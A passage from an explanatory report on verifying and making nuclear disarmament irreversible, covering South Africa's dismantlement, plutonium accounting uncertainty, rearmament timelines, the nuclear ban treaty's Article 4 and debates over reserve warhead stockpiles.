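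A larger programme, agreed in 1993, had Russia dilute 500 tonnes of weapon uranium and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. Mayhew and colleagues report that American monitors couldn't watch Russia dismantle the weapons or cut up the uranium parts. They could take gamma measurements between the stages and watch the later, less secret ones, while Russian monitors followed the fuel in the United States. This monitoring gave both sides enough confidence to continue for two decades, but it covered uranium that had already been removed from the warheads. No nuclear treaty has yet implemented a procedure for monitoring warheads or pits.

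### How inspectors reconstructed South Africa's programme

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up, and it did so before telling anyone. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), President F.W. de Klerk ordered engineers in February 1990 to dismantle six finished devices and an unfinished seventh. By 6 September 1991, ten days before South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect, they had melted down all the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation.

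South Africa then declared its uranium to the IAEA without mentioning the weapons. The inspector Demetrius Perricos recalled in an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, that the country had melted the bombs into ingots and presented these as part of its starting inventory. The agency's first report, in 1992, found apparent discrepancies in the uranium accounts of both enrichment plants but no evidence that the list of facilities or material was incomplete. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the report mentioned no sign of a weapons programme. De Klerk announced the programme on 24 March 1993, one day after officials finished destroying most of the secret documents.

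The IAEA sent a team to check South Africa's account. About a dozen people studied the uranium while others examined the weapons work, according to Kelley's *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020). Kelley, an American former weapons engineer, was the only IAEA employee with clearance to look at the bomb designs.

In principle, inspectors can check an enrichment plant by comparing the uranium-235 that went in with the amounts in the product and the waste. Another inspector told PNNL that this was difficult in South Africa because nearly all the material was in the waste, which the operators considered worthless and hauled away. But the operators had kept detailed records for about 15 years, and the team used thousands of them to work out when the plant had run, how much it had lost to chemical reactions, and how much weapon uranium it could have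 made.

For the weapons, the inspectors compared the plant's records of uranium sent to the bomb-makers with records of uranium returned. They also matched the serial numbers on surviving parts with logbooks and brief handwritten lists of what the engineers had taken apart. But nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first device, which South Africa had built for a possible underground test, or the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments.

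In September 1993 the IAEA said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa could have made was consistent with the amount it declared. Hans Blix, then head of the agency, later said this careful wording reflected the "difficulty, indeed impossibility, of giving categorical statements". He was speaking when South Africa gave the agency a ploughshare made from bomb parts (IAEA, *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister*).

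The agency's report gives no figure for the remaining discrepancy, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If South Africa made about 400 kilograms of weapon uranium and the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 10 percent, the uncertainty would be 40 kilograms. That is less than the roughly 55 kilograms in one of South Africa's simple bombs, but enough for one bomb of a more efficient design.

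The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) reports that inspectors spent years measuring small amounts of uranium in thousands of waste drums. The IAEA's annual statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries where the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

South Africa also kept several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which it still held in 2019 and considered a strategic national asset, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024) cites a minister's confirmation that the country still had a stockpile, though the level of enrichment was secret. South Africa had also kept the machine tools that shaped the bomb parts, for use in commercial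 work. Kelley adds that in 1993 the former bomb factory was making magnets of a kind used in uranium centrifuges, and that this work may have helped the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan.

Based on material alone, South Africa could reverse its disarmament more easily than a country that had disposed of its uranium. Yet it has shown no sign of doing so in more than three decades. This supports Ritchie's view that a state's intentions matter as well as its capacity.

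Verification also conflicted with irreversibility. Inspectors needed drawings and logbooks to check South Africa's account, but the same papers could help someone rebuild the bombs. They advised South Africa to keep the remaining archive for three months in case they had more questions, and then destroy it. The agency later lost most of its own records of the visits. Some turned up in 2008, but Kelley writes that a file clerk destroyed them the next year. The loss was serious because, according to VERTIC (2021), the case is the only practical experience of verifying how much material an enrichment programme had made outside international safeguards.

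### How many weapons could an accounting error hide?

South Africa had one small programme. The United States and Russia made plutonium for decades at several sites, so the same kind of error would matter far more in their case.

In 2000, the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium. A 1 percent error in accounting for one country's 34 tonnes would be 340 kilograms, enough for 85 weapons at 4 kilograms each, and a 2 percent error would be 680 kilograms, enough for 170. The IAEA uses a more cautious figure of 8 kilograms for a first weapon, which would halve both weapon counts.

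Errors of this size are realistic when accountants reconstruct decades of production. The US government made or acquired about 112 tonnes of plutonium up to 2009, and its records differ from its measurements by about 2.4 tonnes, or 2 percent. Most of the gap probably comes from poor early measurements and from plutonium left in pipes and waste. But at 4 kilograms each, 2.4 tonnes would be enough for 600 weapons, and a foreign inspector couldn't prove from the accounts alone that none of it was in a secret store. Inspectors can measure a container of plutonium in front of them much more precisely, but it is harder to know whether they have seen every container.

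An uncertainty of 85 weapons would hardly affect the balance between two countries with thousands each, but if everyone else had disarmed, even ten hidden weapons could be decisive for a while.

The usual reply is that a cheating government would have to evade more than material accounting. To use hidden plutonium, it needs engineers, explosives, guards and money, and it has to keep everyone involved quiet. Foreign intelligence agencies might intercept a message or notice an unexplained bunker, and an employee might talk. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret weapons plant. Years before de Klerk admitted that South Africa had had a bomb programme, most analysts believed it existed.

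Many weak checks can add up to a strong one. If ten checks each have a 10 percent chance of exposing a hidden programme, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. With 20 checks, it is 88 percent. These figures assume that the checks are independent, but a careful cheat would try to make them fail together. If one well-chosen hiding place defeats the satellites, inspectors and informers all at once, 20 checks may be little better than one.

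These methods are also better at finding an active programme than a small store of finished warheads. A store needs few people, produces no waste and may never involve a revealing message. Vanunu's disclosure came only after Israel had been making plutonium for about two decades. He spent 18 years in prison for it, and Israel kept its weapons. A treaty could protect people who report violations and require governments to investigate their reports. Even so, a state that gave up its last warheads would have to accept some risk that another had kept a few.

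### What has to go besides the warheads

A country that has destroyed all its warheads can build more unless it also gives up the means to make them. Cliff and colleagues describe a highly irreversible end state as one where the country has eliminated or converted everything they list as making rearming easy (pits, weapon-usable material, plants and delivery vehicles) and all remaining nuclear material is under international safeguards.

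Delivery vehicles may be the least practical item on this list. Mayhew and colleagues point out that almost every type outside the American and Russian strategic forces can also carry conventional weapons, so governments would probably refuse to give them up. Closing enrichment and plutonium plants is more promising because it also gives inspectors less to check and a better chance of noticing a new plant under construction. But many countries want enrichment for power reactors, and Herzog (2025) argues in *Layered Verification* that in a world without nuclear weapons, advanced civilian programmes would need close monitoring too, not just the former nuclear powers.

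Ritchie, whose account of irreversibility also covers skills and institutions, distinguishes weak decline from strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making something but could easily start again. In strong decline, the equipment is gone and the people who knew how to use it have retired or died. Much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning workers learn it on the job and can't fully write it down.

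The W76 warhead contains a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that the United States stopped making around 1989. When engineers needed more in the 2000s, few of the original workers were left and the records were incomplete. Their first batches didn't work properly, partly because the original process depended on an impurity that nobody knew was important. It took them several years to get it right.

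But they did get it right. Ritchie's own account of the 1990s ends similarly. Senior American officials lost interest in nuclear weapons after the Cold War, military careers in the field became less attractive, and the laboratories lost experienced staff. Critics complained of "structural" disarmament, and the government then acted to stop the decline. Skills can fade without any decision to disarm, but a rich state can recover them if it notices in time and still has some of the people who had them.

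Former weapon scientists may also sell their knowledge or continue weapon research elsewhere. Mayhew and colleagues recount that 16 South African experts threatened to sell weapon secrets after losing their jobs, but later admitted they were bluffing to get better retirement terms. After the Soviet collapse, the United States and other countries funded civilian work for Soviet weapon scientists, partly to keep them from selling what they knew. Inspectors can confirm that a laboratory has closed, but they can't easily tell whether its former staff are doing weapon research at a university or a private company.

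### Is the time needed to rearm a good measure?

One way to compare these measures is by how long a country would need to rearm after taking them. Mayhew and colleagues estimated this time for a country that wants at least ten weapons, except where the table gives another number.

| Step completed | Time needed to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Pits destroyed, pit plant still working | Months to a year |
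| Pit production stopped | Months or years more for about 10 to 100 pits |
| Pit plant destroyed | Several years |
| Weapon material converted | At least two to five years more |
| Military plants for making the material destroyed | About five years more, or less with civilian plants |
| All enrichment and reprocessing plants destroyed | Five to ten years more for a few dozen weapons |

The measure is useful because it puts very different actions on one scale. It suggests, for example, that a treaty should deal with pits and pit plants together.

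But the figures are expert judgements, and no established nuclear power has tested them. The rows add up to well over a decade, but rebuilding could take less time because a country could work on several plants at once. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in about four years, starting with almost no plants and little knowledge. A government could also go faster by ignoring safety rules, and 3D printing might make it easier to produce small numbers of pits in secret.

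The total time a state needs to rearm also matters less than how much of it is left when other countries find out. Suppose one state needs 12 months and its neighbours notice after two, which leaves them ten months to respond. Another state needs 36 months but works in a hidden plant that nobody finds until month 33, which leaves its neighbours three months. Judged by total time, the second state's disarmament looks three times as irreversible, but it gives its neighbours much less protection.

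Inspectors therefore have to keep monitoring after the last warhead is gone. An article on the blog Arms Control Wonk argues that this would be harder in some ways than the IAEA's current work, because inspectors would need access to highly sensitive defence information and would have to look for weapon work that involves no nuclear material. A demonstration for visitors cannot replace these inspections. When North Korea announced in 2018 that it had destroyed its nuclear test site, it invited journalists but no technical experts. Mayhew and colleagues write that North Korea is now suspected of rebuilding the site.

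Early warning helps only if governments act on it. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't punish anyone. Ian Anthony pointed out in his study for SIPRI that the council couldn't act against one of its five permanent members, because each has a veto. Those members, the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, would have the most warheads to dismantle and the most experience to draw on if they decided to rebuild.

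## What does the nuclear ban treaty mean by irreversible elimination?

A nuclear-armed state that joins the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) must eliminate its whole weapon programme, including its warheads and factories. The treaty has been in force since January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so nobody has yet applied these rules. They are still the most detailed legal answer to what a government must do for its disarmament to count as irreversible, a question the NPT parties have left open since 2000.

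Article 1 forbids every party to possess or stockpile nuclear weapons. Article 4, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, sets out what a state must do if it recently had nuclear weapons, still has them, or hosts another country's weapons.

### Article 4, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 covers states that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, the day negotiators adopted the treaty, but disarmed before joining. It doesn't apply to South Africa, which melted down its bombs by 1991 and joined in 2019. The state must already have ended its programme and eliminated or irreversibly converted all its weapon-related facilities. It then has to cooperate with a "competent international authority", which verifies that the elimination is irreversible and reports to the other parties. The state must start negotiating a safeguards agreement with the IAEA within 180 days of joining and bring it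 into force within 18 months. The agreement has to be broad enough to give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Paragraph 2 covers a state that joins while it still has weapons. It must take them out of operational status immediately and destroy them as soon as possible, by a deadline the parties set. Within 60 days it must submit a time-bound plan for the verified and irreversible elimination of its programme, again including the facilities. The authority negotiates the plan with the state, then submits it to the parties' next meeting for approval.

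Paragraph 3 requires this state to conclude a safeguards agreement too, but it doesn't have to start negotiating until it has carried out the plan, and it then has another 18 months to bring the agreement into force. Unless the plan provides for monitoring in the meantime, the state could go 18 months after eliminating its last warhead without the inspections meant to detect a new one.

Paragraph 4 requires states that host another country's weapons to have them removed promptly, but the owner can take them home intact. An American bomb flown back from Europe could go straight into the American reserve. The host couldn't accept it again, because Article 1 bans stationing. Paragraph 5 requires progress reports, and paragraph 6 requires the parties to designate the authority.

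The word "irreversible" appears six times in Article 4, always describing the elimination of a programme or the conversion of a facility. For the weapons themselves, the verb is "destroy". The treaty doesn't define either word, but under this wording a government that destroyed every warhead and kept its pit factory running would still be violating the article.

### Is there any room for a reserve?

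Article 4 treats deployed and stored warheads alike. Moving a warhead from a missile to a depot was enough to reduce the count under New START, but it fulfils only the first duty in paragraph 2, which is to remove the warhead from operational status. The state must still destroy it. Article 16 forbids reservations, so a state can't join on condition that it keeps a few warheads.

A state that is still disarming does have something like a reserve. Halfway through a ten-year plan, a country that began with 5,000 warheads might have 2,500 intact in storage. But it couldn't lawfully redeploy them, and it would have to keep reducing the number.

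Stored pits are a harder case. The US government considers that a warhead ceases to exist once technicians separate its pit from the high explosive. In *Setting the Deadline for Nuclear Weapon Destruction*, Kütt and Mian (2019) reject this definition because it leaves parts that a country could quickly reassemble. The Pantex plant reported about 3.7 million stored weapon components in 2012. Kütt and Mian propose that a weapon counts as destroyed only when its nuclear parts and electronics can't be used in another weapon without substantial further processing. A pit would meet this standard if it were crushed, but not if it were kept intact. Even if the parties preferred the US definition, pits kept for future warheads would surely still be part of the programme that the state has to eliminate.

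The state could probably keep its plutonium, though. The IAEA agreement requires assurance that declared material remains in peaceful use, but doesn't require the state to dispose of it. A government could convert its pits to plutonium oxide and keep tonnes of the oxide under inspection. Kütt and Mian recommend final disposal as part of ending the programme, but don't think a state has to finish disposal by the deadline for destroying weapons.

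Enrichment plants raise a similar problem. The treaty requires a state to close or convert a plant that made weapon uranium, but it doesn't ban enrichment for reactors, so the owner would probably offer to make reactor fuel there. The same machines could enrich uranium to weapon grade again. The treaty has no test for whether such a conversion is irreversible. To call it irreversible, the authority would have to rely on continued inspections or demand that the state remove equipment.

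Article 4 doesn't mention trained staff at all. At the parties' third meeting, in March 2025, a member of their Scientific Advisory Group divided a weapon programme into six parts:

- the government institutions that fund and staff it
- the plants that supply nuclear material
- component factories
- research, testing and warhead assembly
- the transport and support needed to use the weapons
- delivery systems.

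An automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025) shows that the group still considered the future of former weapon workers a question for study. Another member suggested using Article 5, which requires each party to outlaw weapon work, with criminal penalties. Such a law could deter a physicist from working on a bomb, but the physicist would still know how to build one. The list also includes missiles and bombers, which Article 4 doesn't mention.

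The withdrawal clause is the clearest limit on irreversibility. Under Article 17, a party can leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Moscow Treaty. If it is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. This rule legally bars a government from leaving during a conflict, when it might most want nuclear weapons, but the treaty has no means of enforcing this.

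Since a state can withdraw from the treaty, its legal promise matters less than how well it has dismantled its factories. The risk from withdrawal is greatest early in the plan. If the United States joined with its current 5,042 warheads, destroyed a tenth of them each year and gave notice after three years, it would still have about 3,000 when the notice expired.

### Why the limit is ten years

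According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the parties set the deadlines that Article 4 required at their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022. A state that joins with nuclear weapons has at most ten years to destroy them. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to eliminate nuclear weapons*, the parties can extend this by up to five years if the state needs the time to "overcome unexpected difficulties in the disarmament process". A state that hosts another country's nuclear weapons has 90 days to have them removed, according to the Disarmament and Security Centre, a New Zealand group.

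The ten-year figure matches the proposal by Kütt and Mian, who began with the world's past record of dismantling warheads. Governments built about 125,000 warheads between 1945 and 2013 and had 17,200 left. After allowing for those used in tests, they must have dismantled more than 100,000, or over 1,400 a year. At that rate, dismantling the nearly 14,000 warheads that existed in 2019 would take about a decade.

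They then estimated how long it would take to dismantle the American arsenal, using government figures for each type of warhead. A B61 bomb takes one and a half eight-hour shifts and a W87 takes five. If Pantex worked on nine warheads at a time, with one shift a day and five days a week, it could dismantle all 6,185 American warheads of 2019 in just under nine years. Working on four at a time, it would need 20 years. For today's smaller arsenal, with a similar mix of types, the same method gives about seven years at nine warheads at a time and about 16 years at four.

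The table shows the average rate that the two largest arsenals would need now, compared with what the two countries have managed before.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Intact warheads, early 2026 | 5,042 | 5,420 |
| Needed per year to finish in 10 years | 504 | 542 |
| Needed per year to finish in 15 years | 336 | 361 |
| Recent rate per year | 69 (2023) | 50 to 200 (estimate) |
| Past rate per year | 1,275 (1994–1996) | about 1,500 (1986–1992, from officials' statements) |

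The United States would have to dismantle warheads about seven times as fast as it did in 2023, but at well under half its pace in the mid-1990s. This looks achievable, because a country that joined the treaty would stop upgrading warheads and could use the same rooms and workers to dismantle them. The Russian figures are much weaker evidence because they come from officials' remarks in the early 1990s, and Russia has never published records that would confirm them.

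The averages also don't show which warheads would be destroyed first. Both countries have retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and either could stay on schedule for almost two years by destroying only those. Starting with them would leave the usable arsenal untouched at first, so the authority would have a good reason to negotiate the order of destruction as well as the rate.

The calculation covers only intact warheads, not the pits the United States already has in storage. If the country also had to crush those within ten years, it would have to process about 2,000 pits a year, based on at least 15,000 in storage and another 5,000 from warheads. Kütt and Mian think workers could flatten pits or fill them with wire quickly, while others dismantle warheads, but no country has tried this on such a scale. The ten-year limit applies to weapons, so the plan could set a later date for the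 rest of the programme.

Kütt and Mian had suggested an extension of up to ten years, but the parties allowed five. The shorter extension puts more pressure on the disarming state, but a bad accident could delay the work by all five years. Kütt (2022) told the Vienna meeting in *Deadlines for nuclear-armed states and nuclear hosting states* that most nuclear-armed states have only one or two dismantlement plants. Contamination at one of them could therefore stop the work. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allowed ten years plus five, and some states still missed its final deadline in 2012.

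The host states' deadline rests on simpler evidence, Kütt's study of earlier removals of American and Soviet weapons from six places, including Cuba, Hungary and South Korea. Each removal took less than 90 days once the government had decided. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Setting the deadline for nuclear weapon destruction under the TPNW* had earlier suggested up to three years.

### The authority that would judge

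Nobody has the job of deciding whether a state has kept the NPT promises on irreversibility. Article 4 of the ban treaty would give that job to an international authority, which would negotiate each disarmament plan, verify that the state had carried it out, and check any state that had disarmed before joining. The other parties would approve the plan and any extension. Under Article 9, the disarming state should pay for the verification as well as for destroying its weapons.

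The treaty allows one or more authorities to verify disarmament. At the 2025 meeting, Indonesia thought the IAEA already had the mandate and legal framework to do this. South Africa also preferred to start with existing organisations and add whatever was missing. Austria wanted the parties to give the narrower task of checking the ban on testing to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network for detecting explosions.

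The treaty's parties can't order the IAEA to take on the work, and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, which all oppose the ban, in practice always have seats on the IAEA's board. A new inspectorate would avoid this political difficulty, but it would need money, trained staff and access to the IAEA's knowledge of nuclear material, so some division of labour between the two seems more likely.

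Under one model from UN researchers and Princeton University, the disarming state would move all its plutonium and highly enriched uranium, including the material still in its warheads, into a closed area under IAEA monitoring. International inspectors would check that the rest of the weapons complex contained none of this material. The state would dismantle its own warheads inside the closed area. A TPNW inspectorate would measure the diluted material as it came out and compare the total with what the state had declared at the start.

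Inspectors would never have to see a warhead's design, so the model avoids much of the trouble with information barriers. But it depends heavily on the first declaration, because closing the accounts at the end wouldn't reveal material the state had never declared.

A working group has studied these choices since 2022. New Zealand has co-chaired it, first with Mexico and then Malaysia. In 2025 the co-chairs called the task a "multi-year mission" and listed six further lines of inquiry. New Zealand also paid for research at the universities of York and Hamburg. New Zealand's delegate summarised the York work for the meeting, saying that disarmament could be made irreversible in practice by "maximising the time, cost and difficulty of reversal". This is close to the scale Cliff and colleagues proposed in 2011, so even supporters of a total ban don't require rearmament to be impossible.

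The first Review Conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. It adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons summarised the results in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). She lists a voluntary mechanism for international assistance, a plan for attracting more members and further work between meetings, but not the designation of an authority, so it seems that none has been designated yet.

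The conference did make the Scientific Advisory Group permanent, and it scheduled the parties' next meeting for late 2028, according to *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026), an analysis on a personal website. A nuclear-armed state could join before then. If it joined before the parties had chosen an authority, the UN secretary-general would have to call an extraordinary meeting. The parties would then have to choose inspectors quickly, because the disarming state's plan would be due within 60 days.

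### Objections and replies

None of the treaty's 75 parties or 26 other signatories has nuclear weapons, and critics are right that Article 4 has not removed a single warhead. Supporters reply that the rules must exist before a state can use them, and that a government considering disarmament now knows the deadline and the procedure. This is a reasonable defence of Article 4 as preparation, but it doesn't show that the article makes disarmament more likely.

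NATO and several nuclear-armed states also say the treaty calls for "unilateral" and "unverifiable" disarmament. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which supports the treaty, answers that nuclear-armed states could agree to disarm together and then carry out the agreement under the TPNW. It also points out that many of these critics want North Korea to disarm unilaterally. But Article 4 doesn't require two states' plans to match. The United States and Russia would have to work out themselves how to keep their arsenals in balance for ten years, and they have never agreed to let each other count the warheads in their depots.

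The parties deliberately left the methods of verification open. The working group's co-chairs argue that inspectors will need different arrangements for different countries, and that experts already have the tools. They also expect cooperation, because a state that had joined would no longer value its weapons and would want to prove that it was giving them up. Inspectors would then need less certainty than in a treaty between rivals.

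This is plausible for a country like South Africa, which had already decided it was safer without the bomb, although it concealed its past programme for two years. It is less convincing for the United States and Russia. Either might join mainly because the other had, and might want to keep a few warheads in case the other cheated. A ten-year plan could also outlast the leaders who agreed to it.

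## Do reserve stockpiles allow deeper cuts or invite a race?

A government can more safely take warheads off its missiles if it stores them, because it can reverse the cut if relations worsen. But its rival may also see the same warheads as a head start in a future arms race. This problem becomes more serious as the two countries deploy fewer warheads.

### Deterrence without weapons

Some strategists have long believed that the ability to build a nuclear weapon can deter an enemy even when the weapon doesn't exist. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces this idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan to put nuclear energy under an international authority. The authority couldn't have defended its plants against the host countries' armies, so the drafters wanted to spread the plants among the major powers. If one country seized the plants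 on its territory, the others could seize theirs to avoid falling behind.

Jonathan Schell turned the idea into a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons. The plan grew out of a 1978 conversation with William Shawn, the editor of *The New Yorker*, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security*. In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, Schell proposed that countries destroy all their nuclear weapons but keep an agreed level of readiness to make new ones. He called this weaponless deterrence, under which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, a critical article in The New Republic, pointed out that he also wanted missile defences. Such defences would make a few hidden weapons less useful.

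The British scientist Solly Zuckerman complained in The New York Review of Books that Schell was merely telling the superpowers to "agree to agree". That was unfair to Schell's account of how a disarmed world would remain stable, but it was a reasonable criticism of what he said about reaching one.

Michael Mazarr, an American defence analyst, edited a 1997 book on a milder version called virtual nuclear arsenals. Countries would partly dismantle every weapon, for example by taking the warheads off the missiles, but could put a few dozen back together within days or weeks. In a 1993 study by RAND, an American research organisation, the major powers would keep a small number of complete weapons and plan to rebuild hundreds, or even one or two thousand, within months.

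The United States and Russia rely on their reserves much less than any of these plans would require, because each also has a large deployed force. Many critics of weaponless deterrence were writing about a world with no weapons ready to fire, so some of their arguments don't apply to the US and Russian reserves.

### Do stored warheads make cuts easier to accept?

Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that without a reserve, the United States would have cut its deployed arsenal much more slowly after the Cold War and might have stopped much sooner. Ford defended the reserve in 2007 as the Bush administration's envoy on nonproliferation, so he isn't neutral. But according to Wilton Park's report on a 2022 meeting, some participants similarly worried that governments might refuse to disarm at all if they couldn't change course when their security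 got worse.

American senators have often wanted a way out of arms treaties. Rodgers and Williams (2023), in *The Irreversibility Paradox*, write that Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged President Reagan to insist on a withdrawal clause in the INF Treaty because he feared that the Soviet advantage in tanks might one day make the banned missiles necessary. They also describe flexibility as a priority in the American debate over New START, which the Senate approved by 71 votes to 26. The Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the plants and laboratories that maintain the warheads.

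Nobody can test Ford's claim by rerunning the 1990s without a reserve, but some large cuts didn't depend on one. In 1991 President George H.W. Bush decided to withdraw all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, with very little domestic debate. The United States later dismantled these warheads instead of keeping them as a hedge, because they had lost their purpose once Soviet forces were leaving central Europe. Pavel Podvig made a similar point to Rodgers and Williams about plutonium. He thinks governments stopped making it for weapons because they didn't need more, and that formal agreements had little to do with it. A reserve probably helps most with cuts to weapons that a government thinks it may need again.

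A reserve that reassures one legislature can alarm another, as it alarmed the Duma during the START II debate, so winning votes in Washington may not be enough to produce a treaty.

Reserves may also discourage cheating. The strategist Herman Kahn argued from 1960 onwards that a country able to rearm quickly could accept an arms control agreement more safely, because it could leave a violator no better off. If a cheater secretly adds 100 warheads and its rival can load 100 from storage soon after finding out, the cheater has spent money and damaged its reputation for a brief advantage.

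The political scientist Kenneth Waltz didn't believe that potential weapons could deter. He argued that only the products of factories can, so deterrence by factories is "deterrence one step removed". He imagined an aggressor who seizes a city such as Hamburg before anyone can rearm, then dares the victim to start a nuclear war to get it back. Experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford that an attacker might plan a war short enough to end before its victim had rebuilt any weapons. This is a serious objection to Schell's plan, but a much weaker one to the present American and Russian reserves, because an aggressor would still face the warheads already deployed.

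A government with a reserve has less reason to panic when a treaty collapses, because it knows it can catch up later. Neither the United States nor Russia has announced an upload of reserve warheads onto missiles or bombers in the ten months since New START expired. That fits this reasoning, but both governments may have had other priorities.

### The race to rearm

The economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known case against relying on the ability to rearm. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960), he argued that an advantage in striking first makes war more likely even if both sides have it, because each has to fear that the other will use it. He also warned that having fewer weapons isn't automatically safer.

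In a 1962 essay, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*, Schelling applied this reasoning to a world without weapons. Countries would still know how to rearm, so they could still race to do so, and the danger would depend on whether a small lead could be decisive. Slower rearmament wouldn't necessarily help, because one country could still win a long race.

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, returned to the subject after four retired American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, called for abolition. He thought the useful question about any country was how many weapons it could field and how soon. If a major war seemed close, he argued, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were already rebuilding. The first to finish a few bombs might use them on its rival's weapon plants, or threaten to unless the rival let in inspectors to dismantle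 the plants. It might also attack the rival's leaders and demand surrender. Schelling concluded that "the urge to preempt would dominate".

He also warned about storing warheads away from their missiles, because an enemy could disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the route between them. The United States had spent decades spreading out its weapons so that one attack couldn't destroy many of them, and central storage would reverse this. This warning applies directly to the stored American bomber weapons at Kirtland, which are all in one depot.

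Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling overrated a handful of bombs. They can destroy cities, but he argued that doing so has never won a war and that small numbers of bombs are not very effective against armies. He added that the major powers would have accepted this before they disarmed, and would have arranged to respond quickly to violations with conventional forces. He expected governments to weigh the drawbacks of rearming instead of rushing into it. This is a fair correction to the idea that any crisis must turn nuclear. But he assumes that the good relations needed for disarmament would last, unlike those between Washington and Moscow in the 1990s.

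Mazarr thought it "highly unlikely" that countries would plan to launch weapons as fast as they reassembled them. Ford doesn't find this reassuring, because a government with a temporary monopoly could ignore its earlier plans. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned to take weapons off alert, argued that the first weapons returned to service would steady a crisis by acting as "ballast". Ford replies that if ready weapons are so steadying, giving them all up makes little sense.

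Ford is right that this undermines Blair's case for having no ready weapons. But Blair's argument also gives a country with a reserve a good reason to keep some deployed warheads that an enemy can't destroy. Schelling himself suggested that the rivals might slow the race by quickly agreeing to let each build a small deterrent force, which they would monitor with the inspections they already had for disarmament. Negotiators could write such a plan into a treaty in advance, while both governments were calm.

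### Why small arsenals are more sensitive

Kahn thought that very deep cuts could be riskier than moderate ones because a country can tolerate a violation only if it is small relative to the existing balance. Twenty hidden warheads are 2 percent of a force of 1,000 but 40 percent of a force of 50. Schelling cited the political scientist Charles Glaser's *The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited* (2008) as one of the few recent works to question the goal of abolition. The instability in Glaser's title comes largely from such proportions. A small force also has fewer weapons to spare in a surprise attack, so hidden or quickly loaded warheads on the other side threaten it more.

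On the other hand, Forsyth, writing for the US Air Force's university, notes that most nuclear-armed states have chosen small arsenals. France kept its force small even while the Soviet Union was building thousands of weapons. If safety depended only on the relative size of arsenals, France would have been in constant danger. But it needed only enough surviving warheads to ensure that an attacker would lose far more than it gained, and it had submarines and an alliance with the United States. France's experience suggests that a small arsenal can be safe if an enemy can't find much of it.

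### A model with illustrative numbers

Suppose countries A and B deploy the same number of warheads and each has 800 more in storage. A starts loading 100 of its stored warheads a month. B takes one month to notice and two more to prepare, then loads at the same rate. By the time B starts, A has 300 more warheads deployed than B. These figures are invented.

If each country began with 1,000 deployed warheads, A now has 1,300 to the other country's 1,000. If each began with 200, A has 500 to the other's 200. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

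| Assumption | A's largest lead | Starting from 1,000 each | Starting from 200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| B responds after three months | 300 | 1,300 to 1,000 | 500 to 200 |
| Inspectors at depots cut the delay to two months | 200 | 1,200 to 1,000 | 400 to 200 |
| Poor monitoring extends the delay to six months | 600 | 1,600 to 1,000 | 800 to 200 |
| A has only 150 warheads in reserve | 150 | 1,150 to 1,000 | 350 to 200 |
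| B has no reserve, only a factory making 10 a month | 750 | 1,800 to 1,050 | 1,000 to 250 |
| Neither has a reserve, and each has a factory making 10 a month | 30 | 1,030 to 1,000 | 230 to 200 |

A lead is most dangerous if it lets A destroy B's weapons before B can use them. Suppose all of B's warheads are on missiles in silos, one per missile, and A needs two warheads to destroy each silo. A would need 2,000 warheads to attack 1,000 silos, which is more than it ever has in the table. It would need 400 to attack 200 silos, and it has only 200 before it uploads but 500 three months later. Under these assumptions, A can attack every silo once its lead is as large as B's deployed force.

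**Speed and visibility.** At 200 warheads each, faster detection reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. With inspectors at the depots, A has the 400 warheads it needs but none to spare, so it would be taking an enormous risk. Without good monitoring, it has twice as many as it needs.

A limit of 150 stored warheads solves the problem in this model, because A can never reach 400. If a treaty reduced deployed warheads but did not limit reserves, each cut would make the problem worse. New START did not limit reserves, but this mattered less because the United States and Russia deployed so many warheads. Even if the United States loaded 900 warheads before Russia responded, its lead would be only half of Russia's deployed force of about 1,800.

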